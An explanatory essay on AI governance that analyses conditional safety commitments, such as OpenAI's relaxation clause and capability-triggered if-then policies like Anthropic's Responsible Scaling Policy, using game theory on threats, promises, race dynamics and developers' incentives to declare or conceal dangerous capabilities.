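# Conditional commitments in AI governance that reward the behaviour they aim to prevent

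## What a conditional commitment is and how it can backfire

A conditional commitment is a public promise or threat to act in a stated way if a stated condition holds. Much of what AI developers and governments have pledged about dangerous AI takes this form. For example, a company promises to add safeguards if its model can help someone build a weapon, or to slow down if its competitors do. A government offers advanced chips to a country that accepts certain rules. Conditional commitments are popular because nobody has to take a precaution before it is needed. But they also give people a reason to make the condition true or to keep it from becoming true, and sometimes that is a reason to do what the commitment was meant to prevent.

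Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI "may adjust" its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. What does that other developer gain by releasing such a system?

Commercially, perhaps less than before. Without the clause, the careless developer ships early while OpenAI bears the cost of its safeguards. With it, OpenAI may soon catch up, much as a shop that matches any lower price spoils a competitor's reason to cut. On other counts the careless developer gains. It will not stand alone for long as the reckless one, which matters if it fears regulators or embarrassment more than it fears OpenAI's next product. And a developer that would like to see safeguards fall across the whole industry can now push them down with a single release. So the same sentence can deter one developer and invite another. (The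 full text, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), attaches conditions, among them that OpenAI stay more protective than the other developer.)

In this case, OpenAI is the *pledger*, the party that makes the commitment. A *rival* is any party whose conduct the commitment may change, such as a competing company or a foreign government. The *trigger* is the event or state that activates the commitment, here the release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The *response* is what the pledger does once the commitment is activated, here lowering its own requirements. The *baseline* is the level of conduct used to measure improvement or breach. A *perverse condition* raises the rival's return from the conduct the pledger wants to prevent.

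Developers often judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what already exists. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI systems from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Under the second baseline, every dangerous release by any developer makes the next one appear to add less risk.

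### Threats, promises and what others expect

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out most of the theory in the 1950s, for wage bargaining, price wars and nuclear deterrence. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) starts from the observation that a threatener usually does not want to carry out the threat. A union that strikes after the employer has ignored its threat loses wages and gains nothing, because "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". A threatener therefore has to bind itself beforehand, where the other side can see it, by staking its reputation or by handing the decision to an agent who will carry out the threat.

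Some threats are credible without a binding commitment because whoever makes them would have reason to carry them out anyway. A firm's threat to cut its price if its competitor does is one example. OpenAI's clause looks closer to this kind of threat, since a developer losing customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards would be inclined to relax its own anyway.

A promise, in Schelling's sense, is a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and the parties need one whenever an agreement leaves someone with an incentive to cheat. His example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding, so both are worse off. Schelling counted the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges for the same reason, because nobody lends to a borrower who cannot be held to the debt.

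Schelling (1960) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that threats and promises also differ in when their maker has to carry them out, which is when a promise works and when a threat fails. Making a threat larger than necessary therefore adds no burden if it works, though the chance that it will fail is a reason for moderation, whereas an oversized promise that works must be delivered in full. A government that offers chips for good behaviour has to supply them every time the offer succeeds, so it should estimate in advance how many countries will qualify.

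In practice, threats and promises come as a pair. Schelling observed that threatening spies with relentless pursuit will not make them come forward unless those who do are given immunity, because otherwise they gain nothing by it. He concluded that threat and promise are best seen as names for different aspects of one tactic, binding oneself selectively and conditionally.

In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, Myerson (2018) argues that the deterrent value of a punishment is proportional to the probability that it follows bad conduct minus the probability that it follows good conduct. If a rival expects a 90% chance of punishment after misbehaving and a 10% chance after behaving, the difference is 80 percentage points and the threat has force. If it expects a 90% chance either way, the difference is zero and the threat has no force, however severe the punishment.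 These probabilities are the rival's beliefs, so a commitment has no effect if the rival hasn't noticed it or doesn't believe it. The same subtraction applies to rewards. If everyone expects a developer to loosen its safeguards by next year whatever happens, its promise to keep them as long as others keep theirs gives the others no reason to do so.

### Why people call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma

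In a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, each can hold back for safety or race ahead. Racing wins the market if the other holds back, and avoids being left behind if the other races. Each therefore does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Schelling's 1956 essay contains a game with this structure, and his solution was an enforceable promise. If the players move in turn, at least one must be able to bind itself not to cheat, and if they move at the same time, both must.

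People in the AI industry describe their own position in nearly these terms. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The statement says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reprinted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow together, but whoever slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring its models well enough to keep scaling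 responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.

States reason the same way. American labs and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that in 2024 a US congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

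The label may be wrong, though, and whether it is matters to a drafter. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and races only if the other races. Either mutual restraint or mutual racing is then stable once both sides expect it.

Whether AI firms race or pace themselves may depend on how large the danger is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while a safety threshold (the state of alignment research, say) advances at its own fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium.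 At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. The firms in the model care only about their own profits; concern for the rest of society would make restraint easier. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before the other reacts.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a commitment has to change how much the rival gains by racing. Reassurance is useless because the rival would race even if it were certain that the pledger would hold back. In a trust dilemma, reassurance may be enough, but a clause that advertises the pledger's readiness to relax its commitment could do damage even if nobody triggers it, by persuading each side that the other is about to race.

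There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but added to their own risk of a setback. The experimenters expected more caution when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. This finding came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and company boards may behave differently from participants in a game. Still, it fits the worry that carelessness spreads from one competitor to the next, and a badly drafted clause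 would make that spread more likely.

### Three families of commitment, and who has the temptation

The most common AI commitments depend on what a model can do. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, called them *if-then commitments*: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. In his example, if a model could walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. The capability level that triggers the duty is the *capability threshold*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies for their most advanced models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

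Here the pledger itself has an incentive to avoid triggering the commitment. In the usual voluntary version, the developer runs the tests, interprets them, and pays for the safeguards if it concludes that the model has the capability in question. Karnofsky points out that a model which seems to lack a capability in testing may display it when somebody prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. A developer that doesn't try very hard to find the capability can therefore honestly report that it found nothing.

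Other commitments depend on what rivals do or on the state of the race. OpenAI's clause is a *relaxation clause*, which lets the pledger lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief on company safety frameworks, found that six developers indicate that they weigh their own risk against that of competitors' models, which could lead them to lower their protections if a competitor's were weaker. A promise to pause if others pause also depends on rivals. These commitments mainly tempt rivals to misbehave. A lax rival can cause the pledger to lower its safeguards without any negotiation, and a rival that stays out of a pause can profit from everyone else's restraint. The pledger can be tempted too. GovAI notes that it is hard to evaluate a competitor's model or to be confident that its protections are weaker, and a company that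 would like to relax its own may not look for the strictest reading of the evidence.

A pledger can also offer *inducements*, which are benefits given in return for stopping or avoiding some conduct. For example, a government might ease its export controls on AI chips for a country that stops its companies from passing them on to forbidden buyers. Here the recipient of the benefit is the one tempted to misbehave. If the reward is for stopping, a country gains from having leaks to stop, because one that never let chips leak can't earn the reward.

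Whether a payment counts as a reward or a penalty depends on the baseline. Schelling's 1956 essay describes a scheme that lacked one. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, announced that countries with especially sound policies would get larger allotments and the others smaller ones, but it had not settled the base figures. Nobody could have told afterwards whether a given country's sum included a reward or a penalty, so the scheme was implausible from the start. The opposite mistake is to announce a baseline that depends on future conduct, which gives the recipient time to behave as badly as possible before the baseline is set.

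### Two failures that look similar

A perverse condition is easy to confuse with a promise that the pledger breaks. Broken and half-broken promises are a real problem in this field, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments appear to have weakened over time without clear justification. The remedy for a broken promise is to make the pledger more reliable, through penalties, outside judges or a reputation it would hate to lose. The same remedy makes a perverse condition more harmful, because the rival can then count on its reward, whereas a relaxation clause that nobody believes is fairly harmless.

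A commitment can also be too weak to matter. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes a game in which a player tries to bind himself by attaching a penalty to the choice he wants to rule out. The penalty must exceed two units. If it is smaller, his opponent can see that he will make that choice anyway, and he would only be inflicting a loss on himself. The response can be too small as well. A week's pause, for example, will not influence a rival that expects to gain six months by racing. A stronger penalty or a larger response may fix this, but if the condition is perverse, a larger response only increases the reward for the behaviour the commitment aims to prevent.

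Schelling and Myerson had opposite concerns about how precisely to state a commitment's conditions. For threats, Schelling wanted as little room for discretion as possible, since any loophole the other side can see weakens the threat. Myerson worried that if the pledger states its conditions too starkly, somebody may find an unanticipated way to meet them that does as much harm as the original conduct. He therefore preferred general principles and a sympathetic audience to interpret them. Both concerns are reasonable, because the precision that makes a trigger credible to a rival also shows the rival exactly how to meet it. Both also use graded responses, in which a small change in conduct brings a small change in treatment, so that a rival gains little by crossing any single line.

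## Testing a clause by what the rival gains from triggering it

A drafter can check a condition for perverse incentives by writing down three of the rival's payoffs and comparing them:

1. Name the rival. It should be one particular company or government, because "the industry" has no single set of interests.
2. Name the conduct the pledger wants to prevent, *b*, and the careful conduct the rival could choose instead, *g*.
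3. Write down *r0*, the pledger's usual response, which is what it would do if the clause did not exist, and *r1*, what it will do once *b* has triggered the clause.
4. Estimate what three outcomes are worth to the rival: care under the usual response, *u(g, r0)*, misconduct under the usual response, *u(b, r0)*, and misconduct under the triggered response, *u(b, r1)*.
5. Compare them. The clause raises the rival's return from *b* by *u(b, r1) − u(b, r0)*.

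If that difference is positive, the condition is perverse in direction. It does damage if it also changes the rival's choice, which happens when *b* was worth less than *u(g, r0)*, the value of care, before the clause and is worth more after it. Suppose care is worth 5 to a rival and the clause raises the value of misconduct from 1 to 3. The rival stays careful, and the clause does no harm until something else narrows the gap. A rival that was going to misbehave anyway doesn't change its conduct either, but it gains more from misbehaving.

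Climate researchers have studied conditional pledges in a similar way. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012) examines whether a conditional pledge by, say, the European Union could induce the United States, China, India or Japan to do more. It first estimates how one party's emission cuts would change the others' costs.

The usual response is easy to misjudge because it depends on what the pledger would actually do, not on what its policy promises. If OpenAI would loosen its safeguards even without the clause, *r0* and *r1* are nearly the same, and the clause only makes the rival surer of the response. In that case, as with Myerson's threats, only the change in what the rival expects matters.

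The drafter also has to use the payoffs as the rival would count them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI developers and assumes that each lab counts only its share of the catastrophe risk that its speed adds, which is a third when there are three labs. A drafter who counts the harm to the whole world as the rival's loss will therefore overestimate how easily the rival can be deterred.

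### One clause, two rivals

In a relaxation clause like OpenAI's, *b* is rushing out a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, *r0* is staying careful, and *r1* is relaxing, so that both developers rush. The numbers below are invented, but each row describes a plausible developer.

| | Both careful | Rival rushes alone | Both rush | Change in return from rushing | Choice without the clause | Choice with the clause |
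|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | −4 | Rushes (7 against 6) | Careful (3 against 6) |
| Rival 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | +2 | Careful (4 against 5) | Rushes (6 against 5) |

Rival 1 wants a lead, and if the pledger speeds up as well, Rival 1 ends up in a dangerous race without one. Rival 2 would be happy for everyone to lower their safeguards. It would be blamed for rushing alone, but that blame disappears once the pledger has relaxed its safeguards too.

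The clause therefore deters rival 1 and rewards rival 2. A more precise trigger or better evidence that the rival rushed won't help with rival 2, which wants the pledger to notice. The drafter would have to change how the pledger responds.

A similar problem appears in the study of international conflict. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast a deterrence model with a "spiral model", in which one side punishes the other, wrongly expecting better behaviour, and gets worse behaviour instead. The spiral works through fear and anger, whereas rival 2 is calm and better off if it triggers the clause. In both cases, the right policy depends on who the other side is.

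A rival that believes the clause can no longer expect to rush alone for long, so it is in effect choosing between both developers being careful and both rushing. Even without numbers, a drafter can ask which of these the rival would prefer.

Often the drafter won't know which type of rival they face. Without the clause, a lapse happens if the rival is of the first type; with it, a lapse happens if the rival is of the second. If each lapse does equal harm, the clause helps only when the second type is less likely than the first. A drafter who puts the odds at 60% for the first type and 40% for the second can expect the clause to cut the chance of a lapse from 60% to 40%. If the odds are reversed, the clause raises the chance from 40% to 60%.

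However, assuming equal harm favours the clause, because a lapse under the clause leaves two careless developers instead of one. If the pledger's own relaxation doubles the harm, the clause helps only when rival 1 is more than twice as likely as rival 2. At 60 to 40, it increases the expected harm.

Someone who thinks in terms of marginal risk will reply that relaxing requirements adds little risk once a dangerous model is already out. OpenAI makes this a condition of its clause. Before adjusting its requirements, it has to assess that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and it also undertakes to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. If OpenAI keeps to those terms, equal harm may be about right. The terms also make *r1* smaller, which weakens it as both a threat and a reward. If they halved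 its effect on the rival, rushing would be worth 5 to either rival, so rival 1 would still be careful and rival 2 would be indifferent. The public acknowledgement might make rushing even less attractive to rival 2 in particular, because it reminds everyone who relaxed first.

### Finding out which rival is present

A rival's view of the risk determines how bad it thinks it would be for both sides to rush. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, models this with two sides that could each build superintelligence. Winning the race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth −*W*. The winner loses control of the AI with probability *q*, a disaster that harms both sides by *D*. If neither builds, both get zero.

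A side that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is above zero only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is 10%. A side that puts the risk below that line, as rival 1 does, is tempted to build while the other holds back. A side that puts it above the line would hold back if it were sure the other would too.

In this model, two evenly matched sides never prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, because their chances of winning and losing cancel out and leave only the risk of disaster. But a favourite with a 70% chance of winning, facing the same ninefold disaster, would prefer an open race to a joint pause if it put the risk below about 4%. It would also build alone, because the model leaves out blame. If the model included a large enough penalty for being the only one to rush, the favourite would become rival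 2. The developer to worry about is therefore a likely winner that thinks the danger is small and has a reputation to protect.

According to the same post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk at 10% or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "definitely non-zero". Statements like the last two don't help a drafter much, because "not zero" covers both 2% and 20%, which lie on opposite sides of the line.

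A rival's exposure to regulators and customers determines how much it loses by rushing alone. The drafter should ask whether each penalty would still apply if the pledger relaxed too. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine worth 2 on any developer that rushes, whatever the others do. The fine lowers the rival's payoff in both outcomes where it rushes, so it cancels out of the formula, but it makes care more attractive. Rival 2 now gets 4 from rushing under the clause and 5 from care, so it stays careful. Rival 1 gets 5 from rushing alone and 6 from care, so it is careful even without the clause.

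Some blame depends on how a developer compares with its competitors. Customers may ask only whether it is worse than they are, and a regulator may defer to whatever the industry normally does. Rival 2 gains when the pledger relaxes because both kinds of pressure then weaken. Some duties are fixed regardless of what competitors do. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. How far such laws restrain a given rival depends on whether they apply to it and how strictly regulators enforce them.

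Position in the race also matters. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants who had fallen behind chose Unsafe development more often, and those ahead chose it less often. The evidence is thin. The effect of a lead after both players had chosen Safe just reached statistical significance in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). Participants' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. This suggests that a drafter will learn more from a company's position in the race than from its managers' reputation for taking risks.

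A developer that has fallen behind resembles rival 1 but is more tempted to rush, because it hopes to catch up that way. The clause discourages rushing but may be too weak to prevent it. If falling behind made care worth only 2 to rival 1, it would rush even under the clause, because rushing would still be worth 3. A leader's response is harder to predict. Leaders were more careful in the experiment, but in the blog post's model the favourite may prefer an open race. Both can be true of the same company, which holds back while everyone else does but would still welcome an open race that it expects to win.

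A laggard that speeds up isn't always breaching an agreement. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, restraint can mean that the leader waits while the laggard develops at full speed, and both slow down once the laggard has caught up. A clause triggered whenever a laggard speeds up could therefore end an arrangement that was working.

Political scientists writing for Good Authority note that leaders tend to conciliate when they should deter, and to deter when they are caught in a spiral. They recommend looking for costly signals of an adversary's intentions and openly debating different explanations of its conduct, as American officials did with Khrushchev's behaviour during the Cuban missile crisis. An AI developer might send a costly signal of care by delaying a profitable release when no law requires it to.

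The rival's attitude to the clause also helps indicate which type of rival it is. The clause leaves rival 1 worse off, with 6 instead of 7, and rival 2 better off, with 6 instead of 5. A competitor that encourages the pledger to adopt a relaxation clause is therefore more likely to be rival 2, at least until it realises that the pledger is watching for this.

### How conditional strategies fare in a model race

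A relaxation clause resembles a strategy that game theorists have studied for decades, in which a player behaves well at first and then copies whatever the other player did last. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) tested this strategy in *To regulate or not*, using a model of a race for supremacy in some field of AI.

Two developers work through a fixed number of rounds. In each round a developer is either safe, which costs something, or unsafe, which costs nothing and is faster (one and a half times as fast in the main example). They share a modest income each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings, and the risk grows with the share of rounds in which it was unsafe. It may also be caught in any round and lose that round's income. The researchers compared developers that are always safe, always unsafe,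 or *conditionally safe*, meaning they start safe and then copy the other developer. They simulated a population in which developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better, to find out which strategy would prevail.

The result depends on the timescale. In a short race, the prize divided by the number of rounds is far larger than the income from any one round, so a developer's payoff depends almost entirely on being first. Copying the rival then works no better than always being safe. Both strategies prevail over unsafe development only if the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of unsafe development. At *s* = 1.5 that is 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off collectively if all were safe, but they rush anyway. The threat of retaliation doesn't stop them because the conditionally safe developer is safe in the first round, which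 lets the unsafe one get ahead, and from then on they move at the same speed. With five developers instead of two, the required risk rises to 94%, since it takes only one unsafe developer to win the prize.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, so retaliation works. An unsafe developer that meets a copier gains for only one round, then has to share the market with an equally fast competitor for the rest of the race. With the researchers' example values and no chance of detection, their formulas imply that the conditional strategy prevails once the risk of a setback exceeds 25%, whereas always being safe prevails only above about 64%.

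Detection reverses the ranking of the two strategies. If an unsafe developer has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, always being safe prevails at any level of risk, while the conditional strategy still needs a risk of about 17% to prevail. This is because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever its competitor is caught, and a developer that copies its competitor's unsafe behaviour can be caught too. So a relaxation clause may be worse than always being safe where outsiders can observe and punish unsafe behaviour.

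These percentages assume that a setback hurts only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues also considered setbacks that destroy the careful co-player's earnings, which is closer to catastrophic AI risk. The short-race results don't change, but in a long race without detection the conditional strategy now needs a risk of 50% instead of 25%. In the model, social welfare includes only the developers' earnings, and unsafe conduct never lengthens the race by, for example, destroying public trust.

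The timescale result matters most to a drafter. Retaliation can take away income a rival hasn't yet earned, but not a prize it has already won. Rival 1's payoff of 3 when both rush depends on the pledger relaxing its commitment early enough to take away rival 1's lead. If the release that triggers the clause also decides the race, rival 1 keeps its payoff of 7 and the clause has no effect.

Fernández Domingos and Han later added a fourth strategy, the aggressive opener, which starts unsafe and then copies the other player. Two aggressive openers never become safe, because each keeps copying the other's unsafe move. In their model of a race lasting nine rounds on average, the most common strategy is always being unsafe when the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, the aggressive opener when it is 60%, and the conditionally safe strategy when it is 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which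 has language models play the same game, uses this shift in the most common strategy as its theoretical benchmark.

### What the comparison leaves out

The most obvious gap in this test is that the rival's payoffs are private information. The drafter has to guess them, and the rival has a reason to encourage a wrong guess. A developer that would gain from triggering the clause can claim that it would strongly object if the pledger relaxed its commitment.

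Rivals can also hide what they are doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose internal models become visible only after a fixed lag. When the risk of disaster is low, joint restraint fails however short the lag. At intermediate levels of risk it survives only if the lag is short enough, and at high levels it can survive any lag. A clause that depends on public releases responds late if the rival has not yet released its best model.

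The comparison also considers one rival at a time, but any competitor can trigger a clause that refers to "another developer". If each of five competitors has an independent 20% chance of being like rival 2, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them is. The clause stops deterring the others once that competitor triggers it, because those like rival 1 can no longer keep the pledger careful by being careful themselves.

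More competitors also make restraint harder in general. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that, above a critical number, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs, because the others slow down only partly. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three labs would get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months if they raced and in 69 months under a common rule.

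Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before (*r1* equals *r0*).

Repeated play changes the comparison less than one might expect. A rival that will meet the pledger again has more to lose by rushing today, so repetition can support restraint that would collapse in a single encounter. Fudenberg and Koh study the harshest version, in which both firms hold back until one defects and then race forever. They prove that, as long as the risk of disaster isn't so high that racing stops being a credible threat, this sustains permanent restraint if and only if each firm prefers joint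 restraint to joint racing. Rival 1 prefers joint restraint by 6 to 3, but Rival 2 prefers joint racing, so the threatened punishment would give it more of what it wants.

Finally, the rival may not believe the pledge, and experiments on climate policy suggest that this matters. In *Climate leadership by conditional commitments*, Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018) had one leader and three followers contribute to a common good. They found that a conditional promise by the leader may help if it is credible and if carrying it out makes a difference to the followers. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten countries with large carbon emissions and found that only unconditional pledges by one country increased public support for ambitious policy in others. Public opinion about the climate is very different from a board's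 decision about a model release, but the result is a reason not to assume that others will imitate a conditional promise.

A rival may doubt that the pledger will act on the clause. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the pledger will relax if the rival rushes, and suppose it expects the pledger to stay careful otherwise. Rushing is then worth 7 − 4*p* to rival 1, which is careful if *p* is above 25%. It is worth 4 + 2*p* to rival 2, which rushes only if *p* is above 50%. If *p* is between those figures, the clause deters rival 1 without giving rival 2 a reason to rush. But nobody can set a competitor's beliefs that precisely, and anything the pledger does to make the clause more credible brings rival 2 closer to rushing.

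## Commitments triggered by what a model can do

If-then commitments tempt the pledger rather than a rival, since the developer that runs the tests also pays for the safeguards.

### From threshold to safeguard

In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky works through one commitment in detail. It addresses the risk that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, allowing many more people to build them. He sets the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, at the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

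Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't do both should not deploy or even store the model. In practice, that probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

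The hard part is finding out whether the model has crossed the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give determined amateurs some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. A human expert could play a future AI over a chat channel, which would show where novices need help. Or the developer could simply quiz the model on chemistry and biology, which was the most common method when he wrote.

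Answering quiz questions is much easier than coaching someone through building a weapon. A low score is therefore reassuring, but a high score proves little because the model may have memorised the answers. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards required once tests suggest that the capability is near.

### What the idea was for

The idea dates from 2023, when Karnofsky worked on it with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. That September, Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on GovAI's blog, that Anthropic's policy and similar ones from other companies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

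If-then commitments appealed to people partly because they could agree on them without agreeing on when dangerous AI would arrive. Those who expected it soon would get safeguards soon, while those who expected it late or never would be agreeing to little more than some testing. Companies would know which protections they needed and by when, and regulators could later adopt rules that somebody had already tried. Karnofsky also hoped for a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safeguards because they can't release powerful models without them.

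He has since said that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal. He expected companies to work hard on safeguards because it would be embarrassing to miss a standard they had published themselves. This pressure only works if a company admits that the standard now applies.

### When it pays to declare

Suppose a developer has found that its model crosses a threshold, and nobody outside knows. Declaring it costs *M*, which covers the safeguards, the delay and the lost sales. If the developer keeps quiet, outsiders find out with probability *d*, and it then loses *F*: fines, lost trust, and the cost of adding the safeguards after all. A developer that cares about nothing else declares only if

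*M* ≤ *d* × *F*.

If *M* is 100, *d* is 0.3 and *F* is 200, concealment has an expected cost of 60, so the developer conceals. Declaring becomes worthwhile if the chance of detection rises to 0.5, the penalty rises to about 333, or the cost of declaring falls to 60. A developer can make only the last of these changes alone, by rewriting its policy.

Most developers do care about something else, such as the damage an unprotected model could do. If a developer counts that damage as an expected loss of 40 to itself, declaring is no worse for it than concealing under the original numbers. But a developer usually bears much less of the harm than the rest of the world does.

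The rule also assumes that the developer already knows what its model can do, but a developer can avoid finding out by not testing. Let *q* be the chance that an untested model has the capability. Testing and then declaring costs *qM* on average. Not testing costs *q* × *d* × *F0* on average, where *F0* is the penalty for having missed the capability. The *q* cancels out, so if the tests cost little, testing is worthwhile only if *M* ≤ *d* × *F0*. People tend to forgive an oversight more readily than a cover-up, so *F0* is probably smaller than *F*.

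If *F0* is 100 and *d* is still 0.3, a developer that doesn't know about the capability has an expected loss of only 30. If its safeguards cost 50, it would declare a capability it knew about, to avoid an expected loss of 60, but it would prefer not to know. As safeguards get cheaper, developers therefore start declaring known capabilities honestly before they start testing thoroughly. A drafter who wants thorough tests needs to penalise inadequate testing, regardless of what the model can do.

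A narrow definition of the threshold also favours the developer. Karnofsky's tripwire refers to a "substantial chance" of success. If the developer interprets this as a high chance, fewer models qualify, and an outsider who suspects that a model has crossed the threshold will struggle to prove it. That lowers *d* even if the outsider has seen all the evidence.

*M*, the cost of declaring that a model has reached the threshold, usually falls as engineers finish the safeguards. A developer that would pay 100 to declare today might pay 50 in six months, and at that point it declares sincerely. An outsider who sees the declaration and the safeguards arrive together can't tell whether the company finished the safeguards on time or delayed the declaration until they were ready.

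### Anthropic's experience with its own policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came close to this structure until February 2026. Under the version in force from May 2025, the company could deploy or store a model if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the stronger safeguards were in place. Declaring that a model had passed a threshold before those safeguards were ready could therefore block a product.

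Anthropic came to think this had bad effects. Williams and Freund report that one of its reasons for replacing the policy was that reaching higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached them and could have left the public with a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track to be good enough. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgments.

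Karnofsky had wanted the change for a year, so he isn't a neutral witness. Still, companies rarely volunteer that their safety assessments were under pressure, and the details fit the rule. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections against misuse and theft because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model's help with weapons posed little risk. Those protections took a lot of work, but the company could build them. The next levels implied security against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky thought the company couldn't achieve in the time available without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years. Outside scrutiny was much the same in both cases, but *M* was larger for the next levels, and that was where he felt the pressure.

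The new policy, version 3.0, kept the existing protections but dropped the pause. It turned the most demanding security standards into recommendations for the whole industry and made some other duties depend on what competitors do. To make up for this, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months.

This remedy also reduces protection, because *M* is mostly the cost of the protection that the commitment was supposed to deliver. A policy that required nothing would get perfectly candid declarations but provide no protection. Williams and Freund worry that without the pause Anthropic is more likely to deploy models whose risks are unacceptable. They argue that a pause would also have been a credible alarm, whereas a report that calls the risk too high and then justifies deployment won't provoke the same reaction. The new reports also do little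 for *d*, because Anthropic mostly sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework.

They still ended up more favourable than they began, because they had never thought a pause likely and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. But according to the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some now regard all such promises from AI labs as worthless. That reaction is understandable, but if it spreads it makes the incentive problem worse, because *F* falls when a company has less trust to lose.

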